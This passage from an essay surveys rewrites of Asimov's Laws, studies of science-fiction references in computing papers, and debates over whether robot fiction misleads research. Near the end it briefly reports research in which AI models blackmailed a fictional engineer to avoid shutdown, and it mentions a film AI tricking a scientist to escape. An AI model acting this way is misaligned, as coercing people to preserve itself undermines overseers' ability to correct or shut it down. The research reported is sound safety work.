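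His proposed oath would bind engineers instead of robots. Under the First Law, a robot would have to recognise harm for itself, which engineers can already do. The oath would therefore mostly avoid the difficulties Kuffner and Blank raised, though an engineer who keeps it would still have to find a way to make the robot safe.

### Murphy and Woods blame the people in charge

"Beyond Asimov" (2009), by Robin Murphy and David Woods, made the same change in more detail. Murphy, of Texas A&M University, works on robots that search for disaster victims, and Woods, of Ohio State University, is an expert on the safety of automation. Murphy described the paper's origin in a CRASAR blog post, *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics* (2009). She had once heard a researcher tell the press that his robot met the First Law because it avoided people. The robot was actually avoiding sources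 of heat, which included people. When she read Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines*, she lost patience with the Laws as a "gold standard for robot ethics" and drafted replacements one Saturday morning.

Murphy and Woods objected to each Law separately. They considered the First Law out of date because armies had already armed robots, and beyond current technology because robots could not reliably recognise people or judge their intentions. They mainly objected that it makes the robot responsible for safety. After an accident, they argued, people treat the robot as a device and look for whoever set it up badly or failed to stop it in time. Legally, too, a robot is a product, and its owner or manufacturer is liable.

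The Second Law required an understanding of language that robots did not have in 2009. Murphy and Woods also thought the law reduced every exchange between a person and a robot to an order. They saw a better idea behind it, which was that robots should take notice of people. For example, a robot in a hospital corridor might need to say "excuse me" as well as avoid hitting people.

They objected that designers often ignored the Third Law. Engineers had known since the 1960s how to let a person drive a robot while software blocked dangerous moves, but many expensive robots still lacked this protection. The extra sensors cost money, and buyers were too confident that nothing unexpected would happen.

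All three objections rest on a distinction between functional and operational morality, terms Murphy and Woods took from *Moral Machines*. A robot has functional morality if it can perceive and reason well enough to make moral decisions itself. Operational morality connects what a robot does to the decisions of the people who design, buy and use it. If a delivery robot knocks down a hospital visitor, functional morality concerns whether the robot saw the visitor and how it weighed the danger, while operational morality concerns who bought it without a bumper, who tested it only in empty corridors, and who sent it out during visiting hours. Murphy and Woods thought that Asimov had assumed functional morality and ignored operational morality, and that operational morality would matter however capable robots became.

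They proposed three laws of their own:

1. People may not deploy a robot unless the whole system, including the people who work with it, is as safe and ethical as the law and the best professional practice require.
2. A robot must respond to each person in a way that suits that person's role.
3. A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it can hand over control smoothly and does not break the other two laws.

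Murphy and Woods meant their first law partly as a rebuke to their colleagues. In 1995 a Carnegie Mellon team crossing America in a car that steered itself had to stop in Kansas because it had not obtained all the permits. Murphy and Woods wanted robots to carry recorders like aircraft black boxes, and researchers to draw up safety plans. They also thought robots should, as a standard feature, stop or return home when they lose their signal.

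Under the second law, a robot could ignore a hacker, or ask for a superior's confirmation when someone gives an order above their rank. This would have helped Andrew, since the bullies had no authority to give him orders.

Their third law deals with a problem that Woods knew from aviation. Norman had described it in his talk, using the example of an autopilot that silently compensates for an unbalanced aircraft until it no longer can, then stops and leaves the pilot with a plane that is suddenly out of control. A warning one minute before the autopilot reached its limit would have given the crew time to prepare. Similarly, if a robot's operator needs ten seconds to understand a situation, and the robot detects a ledge four seconds before it would go over, the robot must be able to keep itself safe for the other six. In Ohio State University's *Want Responsible Robotics?* (2009), Woods said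 that nobody wants a robot to drive off a ledge "unless a human needs the robot to drive off the ledge".

The new laws are more practical than Asimov's, but only the first places a duty directly on people. The other two begin with what a robot must do and leave the reader to infer that somebody has to build it that way. Murphy explained in her post that the laws took this form because she had insisted on three that matched Asimov's, "sticking with literary convention to make a point". She agreed with Woods that anyone who really wanted laws should start over. The form was meant to get attention, and it brought her hate mail. It also invited confusion. Ohio State's press release about the paper gives Murphy and Woods's title, the "Three Laws of Responsible Robotics", to Asimov's originals.

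### A retreat in the New Forest

In September 2010 about 25 people met in the south of England to discuss the ethics of robotics. Two public funders of British research, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council, had invited roboticists, lawyers, philosophers, psychologists and artists. The group drafted five rules, which became known as the EPSRC Principles of Robotics.

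In *Can robots be Three Laws safe?*, Winfield (2010) wrote that Asimov's Laws inevitably come up in any discussion of robot ethics. He had always insisted that they had "no value whatsoever", because Asimov had invented them to create moral ambiguity in stories. He now had to revise that opinion, because a group he belonged to had managed to draft a new set of laws for the designers and operators of robots.

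Lilian Edwards, a specialist in technology law, gave a fuller account a day later in *Edwards' Three Laws for Roboticists* (2010). She wrote that Britain and America had inherited a fear of killer robots from *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator*, and that robotics might face a backlash like the one against genetically modified crops. The discussion then reached "a familiar place", the question of whether to rewrite Asimov's Laws. She thought that robots could not understand or reason about commands in ordinary language and would not for the foreseeable future, a prediction that has not held up well. But she also credited Winfield with the point that the people who design, sell and use robots can already understand laws and are the ones responsible, which is true whatever robots can understand. She wrote three laws for these people on the back of an envelope.

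Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher then at the University of Bath, helped to write the five EPSRC principles of robotics. Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, confirmed that the first three were "intended as corrections of Asimov's laws". She wrote that the government feared the public would reject robots, and wanted to draw media attention away from particular people who had been promoting fear of them. By her account, the funders had not asked for a document, but the academics wanted something to show for their time. Bryson was writing more than five years later, though she said she had checked her account with co-authors, who agreed with it.

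All three accounts suggest that the group chose Asimov largely because the public knew him. When a reader objected that existing law already covered most of what Edwards had written, she largely agreed, but said the aim was to give designers and users a blueprint and "above all, to reassure the public". The principles came with seven messages for researchers. The last, which appears in the draft Winfield (2011) published, was a promise to contact journalists who print mistakes about robots.

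The table sets the corresponding rules side by side. The wording of the principles follows Winfield, in *draft ethical principles of robotics*.

| | Asimov | Murphy and Woods | EPSRC principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harm** | A robot may not injure people or let them come to harm | People may not deploy a robot unless the whole system meets the highest standards | People should not design robots solely or mainly to kill or harm humans, "except in the interests of national security" |
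| **Orders** | A robot must obey people | A robot must respond to people according to their roles | Humans are the responsible agents, and robots should comply with existing law, including privacy law |
| **Self-protection** | A robot must protect itself | A robot must be able to protect itself and hand over control smoothly | Robots are products, and their makers should ensure that they are safe and secure |

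Two further principles have no counterpart among Asimov's three Laws. Designers should not use a robot's appearance to deceive vulnerable people, and it should always be possible to find out who is legally responsible for a robot.

Bryson explained that a robot is not a responsible party, so strictly speaking it cannot kill anybody. The first principle therefore concerns people who would use a robot as a tool for killing. Most of those present would have preferred to ban this use completely. But armies already used robots as weapons, and the group decided that opening with a rule everybody knew to be false would reduce their influence. They therefore allowed an exception for national security, which makes the principle much weaker in war than the First Law. Bryson still thought it important that robots not be weapons in civil society.

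Obedience also implies a moral agent, so the second principle replaces it with ordinary legal compliance. It mentions privacy specifically because a robot in a home can see and hear a whole family, who may treat it like a pet and forget that it can send what it records elsewhere. Bryson wrote of the Third Law that "robots have no selves" to protect. The third principle instead protects people from badly made robots, and gives the maker the same liability as the maker of a car or a power tool.

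She also used a car to explain the fifth principle. If you hear a horrible noise and find an empty car in the side of your house, you can trace the owner from the number plate, and you should be able to trace a robot's owner too.

The fourth principle, that a robot should make its machine nature plain, was the most controversial among roboticists. Some of them wanted to build companions for lonely people and thought a little deception was necessary. Bryson answered that experiments should settle whether it was. People become attached to characters in novels without believing they exist, so a robot might comfort somebody who knows it is a machine. She worried about owners who go too far, for example by hiring a house sitter so that the robot won't be lonely. Brown mentions a similar, earlier proposal, made in response to Asimov's Laws, that human-looking robots should always identify themselves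 as robots.

Some people at the time wanted ethical rules for robots as well as for roboticists. Under Winfield's post from the hotel, a reader called Michael recommended a video, "The Ethical Robot", which Winfield identified in his reply as part of Michael and Susan Anderson's project. Winfield said that programming robots to behave ethically would take years of research, and that guidelines for designers and sellers were more urgent, especially for robots that work with children. Four years later he was running his own experiments with a robot at the edge of a hole, so he evidently saw some point in machine ethics as well as in duties for roboticists.

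### Rewriting the Laws

A rewritten law can keep Asimov's assumptions even when its author rejects them. Under the third law on Edwards's envelope, makers should ensure that robots are safe and secure, but she added in brackets that this "does not exclude" a reasonable capacity for robots to "safeguard their integrity". The bracketed text comes from Asimov's Third Law and has little to do with product safety, and the published version drops it. The group also changed her first law, which had referred only to robots designed "to kill". A reader of her blog had pointed out that this would rule out automated slaughterhouses, and the final wording refers to killing or harming humans.

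The final EPSRC principles kept little of Asimov's form. There are five of them, they address people rather than robots, and they are not ranked. Only the subjects of the first three, and their order, still follow his Laws. Murphy and Woods kept more, including the number of laws, the ranking and two sentences about what a robot must do.

Neither Murphy and Woods nor the EPSRC principles kept the clause about inaction, though it would be easy to rewrite for people. For example, a company that learns of a dangerous fault in its robots should recall them, and an operator who sees a robot heading for a crowd should stop it. Murphy and Woods discussed people who fail to stop a robot in time, but their first law covers only the decision to deploy it. The EPSRC principles leave such duties to existing law, which in many cases already imposes them. The omission probably did little harm, but such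 gaps can occur when authors correct a text one line at a time.

Starting from Asimov may also affect which subjects get a rule. His Laws don't cover jobs or the environment, and neither do the EPSRC principles. In a note added in 2023, Bryson praised the AI principles that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019, partly because they mention sustainability. She regards them as essentially the five EPSRC principles in a slightly different order, with the rule about weapons replaced by one about human wellbeing. The comparison is generous, since the EPSRC principles only implied the point about wellbeing. But if she is even roughly right, most of the content survived after governments dropped the form of Asimov's Laws, so the form had probably not distorted it much.

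Roboticists have been slower to give up the form of Asimov's Laws. Robohub's *An updated round up of ethical principles of robotics and AI* lists the Laws ahead of Murphy and Woods's and the EPSRC's, as if all three were the same kind of document. Rodney Brooks, who has worked in robotics for almost five decades, also published three laws of robotics, in honour of Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, his two favourite science-fiction writers as a boy. He presented them as things he had learned from his work. Brooks (2024), in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, added another three, about how people perceive AI systems, how the systems operate in the world and how hard it is to make them general-purpose. Both sets keep Asimov's title and number, but they are observations rather than rules for robots to obey.

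## How often research papers refer to robot fiction

Maja Matarić thought that every roboticist knew Asimov's Laws and that nobody took them seriously. Other researchers have tried to go beyond such impressions by counting references to science fiction in large archives of papers. Most of them wanted to know how films and novels affect the design of devices and interfaces, so their results are only indirect evidence about machine ethics and AI risk writing.

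### Eighteen robots from the screen

In *Reflecting on the presence of science fiction robots in computing literature*, Mubin, Wadibhasme and colleagues (2019) searched the full text of the ACM Digital Library, the archive of the main American computing society, for eighteen robots and AIs from films and television. Each was either in Carnegie Mellon University's Robot Hall of Fame or ranked high on a list compiled by IMDb users. The team found 121 relevant mentions in 102 papers from 1973 to 2017, or between two and three papers a year on average.

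Four characters account for almost exactly half of the mentions. WALL-E, the rubbish-collecting robot of the 2008 Pixar film, leads with 20. HAL has 15, R2-D2 from *Star Wars* has 13, and Data, the android in *Star Trek*, has 12. The killer robot of *The Terminator* has only 2. WALL-E's 20 mentions came in only about ten years, while HAL, who was already famous in 1973, averaged one mention every three years.

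The team also recorded which features of the robots interested researchers. WALL-E ranked first for emotions, voice, gestures and personality, and Skynet ranked first for intelligence. Voice and dialogue were becoming a popular subject. Researchers mostly used favourable mentions to explain something to readers, and less often to say where an idea had come from. This suggests that many of them were designing machines for people to talk to, and had little reason to discuss whether a machine should obey orders.

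Sixty of the mentions were utopian in tone, 40 were neutral and 21 were dystopian. Mubin and colleagues thought researchers were neglecting the darker side of science fiction, perhaps because it made them nervous or they did not know it well. A simpler explanation is that someone designing a friendly household robot can learn more from WALL-E than from a Terminator. The low figure for *The Terminator* doesn't contradict Yudkowsky's experience. He was describing what people said when they first heard about advanced AI, and researchers choose the examples in their papers more carefully.

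The labels for tone also hide differences that matter for machine ethics. One paper in the dystopian group attributed HAL's behaviour to designers who had not ranked its goals properly. A paper in the utopian group described a chatbot's being less intelligent than HAL as a shortcoming. The first paper makes a point about conflicting instructions, much like the one in "Runaround", but it would have received the same label if it had only called HAL frightening.

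Philosophical papers mentioned the robots more often than technical or theoretical ones. If the same is true outside computing, an estimate based on an archive of computing papers will be too low for machine ethics, a field that philosophers helped to found.

### Searching for the words "science fiction"

Philipp Jordan, one of Mubin's co-authors, studied the subject for his doctorate at the University of Hawaii. In *Investigating the Intersection of Science Fiction, Human-Computer Interaction and Computer Science Research* (2018), he complained that earlier work relied on scattered anecdotes, small samples or examples that the researchers had picked themselves. He preferred to search for the phrase "science fiction", which finds references to any story as long as the author uses those words.

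*Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science-Fiction in HCI Literature* (Jordan, Mubin and colleagues, 2018) searched 5,812 papers from the main proceedings of CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, for six spellings of "science fiction". The phrase appeared in 83 papers, or 1.4%. These papers contained 175 mentions in total, but 51 of the 83 had only one.

The researchers then read all 83 papers and set aside 31 as irrelevant. In one of these, a participant in a study of internet searching mentions looking for children's science-fiction books. Another 31 papers referred to science fiction in general, and 21 named a particular work or author. So about one paper in 280 referred to specific fiction in a way relevant to its research. More than a third of the papers that the search found were irrelevant, which is a good reason to distrust counts made without reading the papers.

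The 52 relevant papers fell into five groups: design theory, new ways of controlling computers, changes to the human body, robots and AI, and visions of future computing. The robots and AI group includes a 2009 paper by Takayama, Groom and Nass about machines that disagree with people. Its title begins with HAL's refusal to obey an astronaut. The paper contrasts Asimov's Second Law with the deaths that followed HAL's disobedience. It is closer to the concerns of machine ethics than most of the study's other examples.

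A panel discussion at the 1992 conference tied for second place among the 83 papers, with nine mentions. The speakers, who included Donald Norman and Vernor Vinge, discussed what user interfaces might look like in future. Vinge's essay on the Singularity came a year later. So even when a paper with a high count features writers who matter a great deal to the history of AI risk, it may be about something else.

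More papers referred to science fiction from 2013 on, and 33 of the 83 papers date from 2015 to 2017. But these counts aren't adjusted for the total number of papers the conference published. If a conference grew from 200 papers to 400 and 2% of them mentioned science fiction in both years, the count would double from 4 to 8 even though authors were no more likely to mention it. The rise also came too late to be much evidence about the founders of machine ethics, who were working around 2005.

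For his dissertation, *A Meta-Study and Content Analysis of Science Fiction in Computer Science Research*, Jordan (2019) searched IEEE Xplore, a large archive of engineering and computing papers. He found 1,647 papers containing the phrase "science fiction" and studied a random sample of 500. If half of the sample had some feature, the share among all 1,647 would probably be within four percentage points of that.

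Science fiction was a niche topic in research. It appeared mainly in opinion pieces, most often as a source of inspiration and new ideas, and over time it spread from informal contributions to a wider range of research papers. Researchers referred to films more often than to books, and the films and shows they named were especially varied between 2014 and 2017. Asimov remained among the writers they named most often, along with Arthur C. Clarke, even as attention shifted towards film and television.

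The finding about inspiration depends on a reader's judgement of why an author mentioned a story. Jordan therefore had a second person classify 125 of the papers and measured how far the two agreed. One of his measures, Cohen's kappa, corrects for agreement by chance. Suppose two readers agree on 80% of papers and would have agreed on 50% by guessing. Kappa is then (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, which means their agreement is 60% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

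Even two readers who agree perfectly can judge only what the text says. A researcher may praise a novel's inspiring ideas in an opinion piece but have read it long after choosing a research subject. Engelberger's case shows how much other evidence, such as dates and colleagues' memories, one needs to connect a story with a decision.

### Where the searches did not look

A search for the names of screen robots would miss Speedy, who is a character in a short story. Even a complete list of robots would leave out the monkey's paw and the sorcerer's apprentice, because neither is a robot. A search for "science fiction" can miss a paper that discusses the Three Laws for several pages without using the phrase. It would probably also miss most references to Goethe's poem about the sorcerer's apprentice, which isn't science fiction.

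The choice of archive matters at least as much. Anderson published her paper on the Laws in *AI & Society*, which belongs to neither of the two societies whose archives Mubin and Jordan searched. The Singularity Institute itself published *Creating Friendly AI*, and Yudkowsky's essay on fictional evidence appeared on a blog. Much of the early argument about AI risk took place on mailing lists. Jordan's search could have found Clarke's article, which was in an IEEE magazine, but a paper in his full set had only a 30% chance of being in the sample he read.

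L. G. Levin had already searched the Web of Science, an index that covers many disciplines, for the titles of twenty science-fiction films. According to Jordan and colleagues, the results included papers on aerospace engineering, economics, political science and biology, but too few on computing. A search for film titles also misses papers that mention Asimov's Laws without naming a film about them.

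### What working systems use

A more direct approach is to count how many of the ethical machines that researchers have designed follow the Laws. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues provide the best list in *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020). They searched eight databases for "implementation" together with terms such as "machine ethics" and "robot ethics", and 37 of the 706 results met their criteria. Following up references and other work by the same authors brought the total to 49 papers describing 48 machines.

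Two philosophers and a computer scientist then classified each paper by the type of ethical theory it used. The numbers below count the entries in their classification. They add up to 50 because the paper that the Andersons and Armen presented in 2004 appears twice, because it described two programs, Jeremy (named after Bentham) and W.D. (named after Ross).

| Type of theory | Entries |
|---|---|
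| Rules or duties | 15 |
| Consequences | 9 |
| Case-by-case judgement | 2 |
| A mixture of theories | 12 |
| The user chooses the theory | 4 |
| Unclear | 8 |

The classification has no category for Asimov's Laws, but some of the systems may still have used them. Tolmeijer and colleagues classified systems by the structure of a theory, not its particular principles, so a robot that obeys the Laws and one that obeys the Ten Commandments would both count as following rules.

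Systems that use Asimov's Laws can also be classified under consequences instead of rules. Winfield's 2014 robot is listed there because it compares the simulated results of its actions. The survey calls Vanderelst and Winfield's 2018 robot an uncontroversial example of this type, although its designers built all three Laws into it. Both descriptions are accurate, since the Laws determined which results were bad and the simulation predicted which actions would lead to them. Someone who looked for Asimov only among the fifteen rule-based systems would miss the 2018 robot.

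At least one of the 48 systems in the survey, or about 2%, is therefore based on all three Laws. The true figure may be higher, because the classification may not identify every system that uses the Laws.

The survey also leaves out the work that used Asimov's name most openly: Weld and Etzioni's planner, Pynadath and Tambe's office agents, and the later *Asimovian Multiagents*. This is probably because these researchers wrote about safety and harm, while the survey searched for terms containing "ethics" or "moral". Adding the three would bring the count to 4 systems out of 51, or about 8%. But that would overstate Asimov's share unless one also added all the safety systems that the search missed and that have nothing to do with him.

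Tolmeijer and colleagues also excluded the term "Friendly AI", saying that it describes theoretical approaches. They credited the term to someone they call Yampolsky, although Yudkowsky had used it in the title of his 2001 book. Excluding it was reasonable for a survey of implementations, but it left the Singularity Institute's main line of work out of the search. Anyone who read the survey as a history of attempts to make machines behave well would not learn that this work existed.

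Some of the survey's content overlaps with the robot stories. The survey lists conflicting rules and imprecise rules as the main difficulties for duty-based systems, and Clarke had found both in Asimov's fiction. But anyone who writes rules for a machine is likely to run into both problems, and the survey cites papers by roboticists and computer scientists from 2007 and 2018 to support these points. The overlap is therefore not evidence that anyone learned about the problems from Asimov.

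No other theory has become the standard choice. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, also from 2020, found no consensus on which ethical theory suits which domain, which technique best implements a given theory, or how to check the results objectively. Few systems seem to have adopted the Laws, even though a famous, ready-made set of rules might have spread easily in such a field. This suggests that Matarić's description of roboticists also fits the people who build ethical machines.

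### Citations that point the wrong way

Citation counts show whether other authors noticed a work. In April 2026 the Australian National University's research portal listed 78 citations from the Scopus database for the second part of Clarke's article, or between two and three a year since 1994. The publisher of Anderson's 2007 paper counts over a hundred citations, or at least five a year.

These figures don't show that Anderson had twice Clarke's influence. They come from different databases, which may cover different journals. Anderson's paper also appeared when machine ethics was becoming a field, so more people were writing papers that might cite it. Clarke's article came out in two parts with separate counts. If the first part also had 78 citations, between 78 and 156 works could have cited the article, depending on how many cited both parts.

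A citation doesn't show that the citing author agrees with the work or has described it correctly. A 2017 handbook chapter on robots in rehabilitation states that Asimov's Laws were widely adopted and are of paramount importance in robotics and machine ethics. It cites a 2008 work by Anderson, almost certainly the print version of her paper on the Laws, in which she argued that they are an unsatisfactory basis for machine ethics. The chapter would add to both a count of citations to Anderson and a count of papers that mention Asimov's Laws, but neither count would show that it used her paper to support nearly the opposite of what she concluded.

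Counting the papers that mention robot fiction has the same weakness, and counting every mention can make it worse. Anderson discusses the Laws throughout her paper to reject them, so her paper would add far more to the count than one by an engineer who adopts the First Law in a single sentence and then builds a robot around it.

### What a better study would record

A simple count of papers that mention robot fiction leaves out a lot of information. For example, Gips's 1991 paper and Weld and Etzioni's 1994 paper each count as one because they quote or discuss Asimov.

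| | Gips | Weld and Etzioni |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple count** | 1 | 1 |
| **Where the Laws appear** | Briefly, near the beginning | In the title and the central argument |
| **Attitude to the Laws** | Rejects them as "laws for slaves" | Adopt part of the First Law |
| **What the paper would lose without them** | A contrast between slaves and equals | Its main question, and the priority of safety over orders |
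| **What it would keep** | Its opening question and its survey of ethical theories | Its planning methods |

If researchers coded every paper this way, they could reach a very different conclusion than they would from a simple count. Suppose 20 papers discuss the Laws in one decade and 12 of them build on the Laws, while in the next decade 60 papers discuss them and 6 build on them. A simple count would suggest that interest in Asimov had tripled, but the number of papers building on his Laws would have halved, and their share would have fallen from 60% to 10%.

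The row about what a paper would lose is the most useful because it separates a story that supplied a question from one that served only as a foil or an illustration. It is also the hardest to fill in, because two careful readers may disagree. Jordan's method of having a second person classify part of the sample would show how serious the disagreement is. A study could also record whether the author cites the original story or someone else's summary of it.

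A study of how often research papers refer to robot fiction would have to cover philosophy journals, research institutes' reports, mailing lists and forum posts as well as computing archives. The search terms would need to include words such as "Asimov", "Frankenstein", "genie" and "sorcerer's apprentice", and someone would have to read the results, since "Frankenstein" is also a surname and a common insult for badly assembled software. To show whether fiction made a difference, the study would also need to include papers on the same problems that don't mention fiction.

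Some of the influence would still be invisible, because authors may deliberately leave fiction out. Jordan proposed interviewing researchers in human-computer interaction about why they refer to science fiction and what makes them reluctant to. Interviewers could ask the founders of machine ethics the same questions. Michael Anderson remembered that people dismissed his subject as science fiction, which would have been a good reason to leave fictional robots like Andrew out of a grant application.

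## The argument over whether robot fiction misleads research

Several critics think robot stories have done harm, although counting how often researchers mention the stories can't show whether they're right. Much of the critics' case appears in *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a December 2018 report by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. The report followed four workshops with more than 150 scientists, literary scholars, journalists, policymakers and others. It covers news and advertising as well as fiction, mainly in the English-speaking West.

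Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal drew on 300 fictional and non-fictional accounts of AI and sorted the hopes and fears in them into four pairs. People hope that AI will lengthen their lives, free them from work, satisfy their desires and protect them. They fear that it will cost them their humanity, make them obsolete, cut them off from each other, and enslave or destroy them. Each fear is the reverse of a hope. For example, a companion that satisfies every desire may leave its owner with no reason to see other people. Whether people felt hope or fear depended largely on who they thought would be in control. An analysis of a collection of over 100,000 film subtitles, presented at a workshop, also found that control, or the loss of it, was a recurring theme in films about AI.

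Most of this argument concerns the public. On research, the Royal Society wrote that hype can draw money into one field at the expense of others, but it named no project that robot fiction had misdirected. The critics make four separate complaints, some better supported than others.

### Bodies instead of software

One complaint is that fiction makes people picture a humanoid robot when they should be thinking about software. The Royal Society said people do this because they take themselves as the model of an intelligent being, they imagine machines doing human jobs, and films need actors.

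Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022), in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, tried to measure how common such characters are. With the help of seven Japanese science-fiction experts, they chose 115 fictional AIs and scored them for features such as language, consciousness, network connection and human shape. A clustering method, which groups items with similar scores, then produced four types:

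| Type | Example | 1912–1995 | 1996–2019 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like character | The robots of *I, Robot* | 39 | 7 | 46 |
| Conscious vehicle or tool that works with people | HAL | 21 | 5 | 26 |
| Networked system that runs part of society | Skynet | 14 | 11 | 25 |
| Simple, inflexible machine | The Robot Mother in "The Mechanical Mice" | 12 | 6 | 18 |

Human-like characters are the largest group, at 40%, but networked systems outnumber them in the newer works. The numbers by period are uncertain because the paper gives slightly different totals in its text. The experts chose characters for variety and left out near-copies, so the shares don't show what audiences usually see. Only seven of the 115 characters first appeared in films.

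*Artificial intelligence in fiction* (Hermann, 2021) describes a 2019 survey in which the German Informatics Society asked a representative sample of Germans to name the best-known AIs in science fiction. The top answers were the Terminator, R2-D2, Data, Agent Smith, Sonny from *I, Robot* and KITT, a talking car. Most of these look human, and all have some kind of body.

Researchers don't always follow the films, though. Anderson did expect ethical machines to resemble people, and half of her argument about the Laws depended on this. But Wiener knew *R.U.R.* well and still worried about a bottle factory, while Weld and Etzioni began with a law for robots and then wrote about a program that deletes files.

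### The machine's will and its makers' choices

Hermann mainly objects that films present the machine's desires as the danger. She argues that machines have no intentions, and that people who take film AI literally forget everyone who designs, pays for, runs and monitors a real system. She calls this "sociotechnical blindness", a term from a 2017 paper by Johnson and Verdicchio. Murphy and Woods had made a similar objection to Asimov's Laws when they moved responsibility from the robot to the people who deploy it.

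Hermann's main example is the film *Ex Machina*, in which a robot called Ava makes a young programmer fall in love with her and then escapes. One of the film's scientific advisers praised it because viewers could spend the evening arguing about whether Ava was conscious. Hermann thinks they should worry instead about software they never see, which manipulates them for other people's commercial or political benefit.

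Heffernan (2023), in *Orga is not Mecha*, makes the strongest claim about researchers. She argues that the idea of superintelligent machines replacing people came from fiction rather than science, because Turing and Good read stories literally. She concludes that Turing mistook Butler's comic novel *Erewhon* for a forecast. In the novel, people destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years, a cutoff they choose after years of arguing over whether to spare the mangle, a device for wringing out laundry. Butler explained in a later preface that he had applied Darwin's theory to machines to show how a "specious misuse of analogy" works.

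Heffernan is right about the joke, but if Gonçalves is right, Turing understood it and was making one of his own. She treats Butler's novel as the source of Turing's prediction, although Turing also gave reasons for it that don't come from Butler. Good mentioned science fiction only after he had finished his argument. Even if Turing and Good had both taken the idea from a novel, readers would still have to judge it by the reasons for and against it.

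Defenders of fiction can answer this complaint with the critics' own readings. Heffernan reads *R.U.R.* as an attack on the people who make the robots. The factory's director promises a paradise without work or poverty, but the owners grow rich, workers lose their jobs and governments use the robots as soldiers. Hermann cites an interpretation of HAL as a picture of organisations that blame "human error" because they can't admit their own flaws. On these readings, the stories do address makers' choices, and people who take them literally are at fault. This defence is only partial, because a story can still mislead its audience if most of them misread it.

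### A short list of rules

The Three Laws may also make ethics look like a short list of rules that an engineer can program into a robot. Osawa and colleagues mention two charters that refer to the Laws, one for robots at Chiba University in Japan and one on robot ethics in South Korea, but warn that the Laws are only a narrative device. Hermann adds that Asimov could build plots on the Laws because they don't work.

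Anyone who offers Asimov's Laws as a solution has misread his stories, but may have understood his essays quite well, since they convinced McCauley that Asimov expected real robots to follow the Laws. Many of the plots are reassuring too. The engineers in "Runaround" get their selenium, and nobody proposes scrapping the Laws. A reader could reasonably conclude that the Laws need good engineers to maintain them, a milder lesson than Clarke drew.

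This complaint applies more to charters and journalism than to the research. The engineers who took Asimov's Laws most seriously, such as Weld and Etzioni, found that even a single word like "harm" took a lot of work to define.

### Attention to present harms

The last complaint came from the Royal Society, which worried that talk of implausible robots could draw attention away from existing problems, such as fragile digital infrastructure, biased decisions and the loss of privacy. These problems are harder to turn into a good story. The Society also thought false fears could lead governments to spend time regulating things that would never need it.

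Hermann gives the debate over robot rights as an example. In 2017 Saudi Arabia made a humanoid robot called Sophia a citizen, so a machine with scripted behaviour seemed to have more rights than Saudi women. Meanwhile, she writes, poorly paid workers, mostly in the Global South, prepare data for AI systems and check violent material for social media companies, and some suffer psychological damage. Her objection would apply to Anderson's argument about what people owe to Andrew, a fictional robot. Heffernan thinks fear of rogue machines also lets the industry avoid responsibility for its damage to the environment.

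These harms are real, but the critics don't measure how much attention fiction draws away from them. A person who worries about Skynet might have ignored biased software anyway, or might have become interested in it because of *The Terminator*. Fear can also be useful. At Royal Society workshops where AI was compared with earlier technologies, some participants thought that frightening stories about nuclear power had helped make the people who worked on it careful about safety.

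The line between present and fictional dangers has also moved. In 2018 the Royal Society wrote that many stories dealt with things "decades if not centuries away". *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) recounts that by 2025, in a test set at an invented company, real AI models from several developers would sometimes blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. The behaviour resembles HAL's, but the paper traces it mostly to gaps in Anthropic's safety training of its model, Claude. That fits Hermann's argument, since the makers' choices were the cause, but it also means that a film plot had pointed to a behaviour worth testing for.

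### What stories make clearer

Defenders of fiction don't need to show that it predicts anything. *Embodiment in 18th Century Depictions of Human-Machine Co-Creativity* makes the case with an unlikely example, a novel by Dorothy Kilner about an intelligent hackney coach that sees and hears without eyes or ears and has a notably English personality. The novel can help scientists decide which problem to work on by letting readers imagine living with an intelligent vehicle, even though it couldn't teach anyone how to build one.

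Osawa and colleagues suggest that designers could score a planned system on the same features used to score fictional ones, find the characters it most resembles, and check whether the problems in those stories could arise in their own work. For a car that shares the driving with a person, they would look at *Yukikaze*, in which a pilot and a combat aircraft's AI have to combine their decisions. For a system that runs public services, they would look at *Beatless*, which deals with who is responsible for such a system's decisions. Asimov's humanoid robots would be a poor guide to either system.

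Stories also show clearly how rules can conflict. Osawa and colleagues found that HAL-type AIs sometimes go out of control because humans give them conflicting orders. In the film *I, Robot*, the central computer, VIKI, is ready to sacrifice some people to save humanity. Hermann accepts this as a thought experiment about judging actions only by their total benefit, but objects to using such stories as a guide to building ethical machines.

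Her objection is reasonable if the story is supposed to provide the answer. It applies less to Clarke, who used the stories only to find faults in a set of rules. But plots make strange test cases because writers prefer conflict. A designer who relied on them would prepare for many attempts to rule humanity and very few biased hiring programs. In *What can science fiction tell us about the future of artificial intelligence policy*, Hudson, Finn and Wylie (2023) tried to correct for this by analysing almost 100 recent works of science fiction alongside their interviews with technologists, writers and other experts about the near future of AI.

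Finally, a famous story gives people from different fields something in common to talk about. A lawyer and a roboticist have probably both heard of the First Law, even if they have read none of the same textbooks. The Royal Society recommended using well-known stories as a starting point for more accurate explanations, and cited a series of short documentaries by Beth Singler. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI Narratives* page lists Singler among the report's authors.

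Hermann uses the last film in that series, *Ghost in the Machine*, to show how this can go wrong. It mixes researcher interviews with a fictional plot in which an AI tries to trick a scientist into letting it out. A child actor plays the AI, so the audience sees a child with a mind of its own in a film meant to explain the science. Hermann also disagrees with Cave and Dihal, who wrote that stories about intelligent machines should "broadly reflect the actual state and possibilities of the technology". She thinks that is a fair demand of science communication, but not of novels and feature films.

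### SciFi-Benchmark

In all these arguments, a story affects AI through a person who reads or watches it and then designs, funds or regulates something. Stories can affect language models more directly, because the text these models learn from includes fiction and a great deal of writing about it.

Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025), in *SciFi-Benchmark*, used a model's memory of stories to write a test for AI. They built it in five steps:

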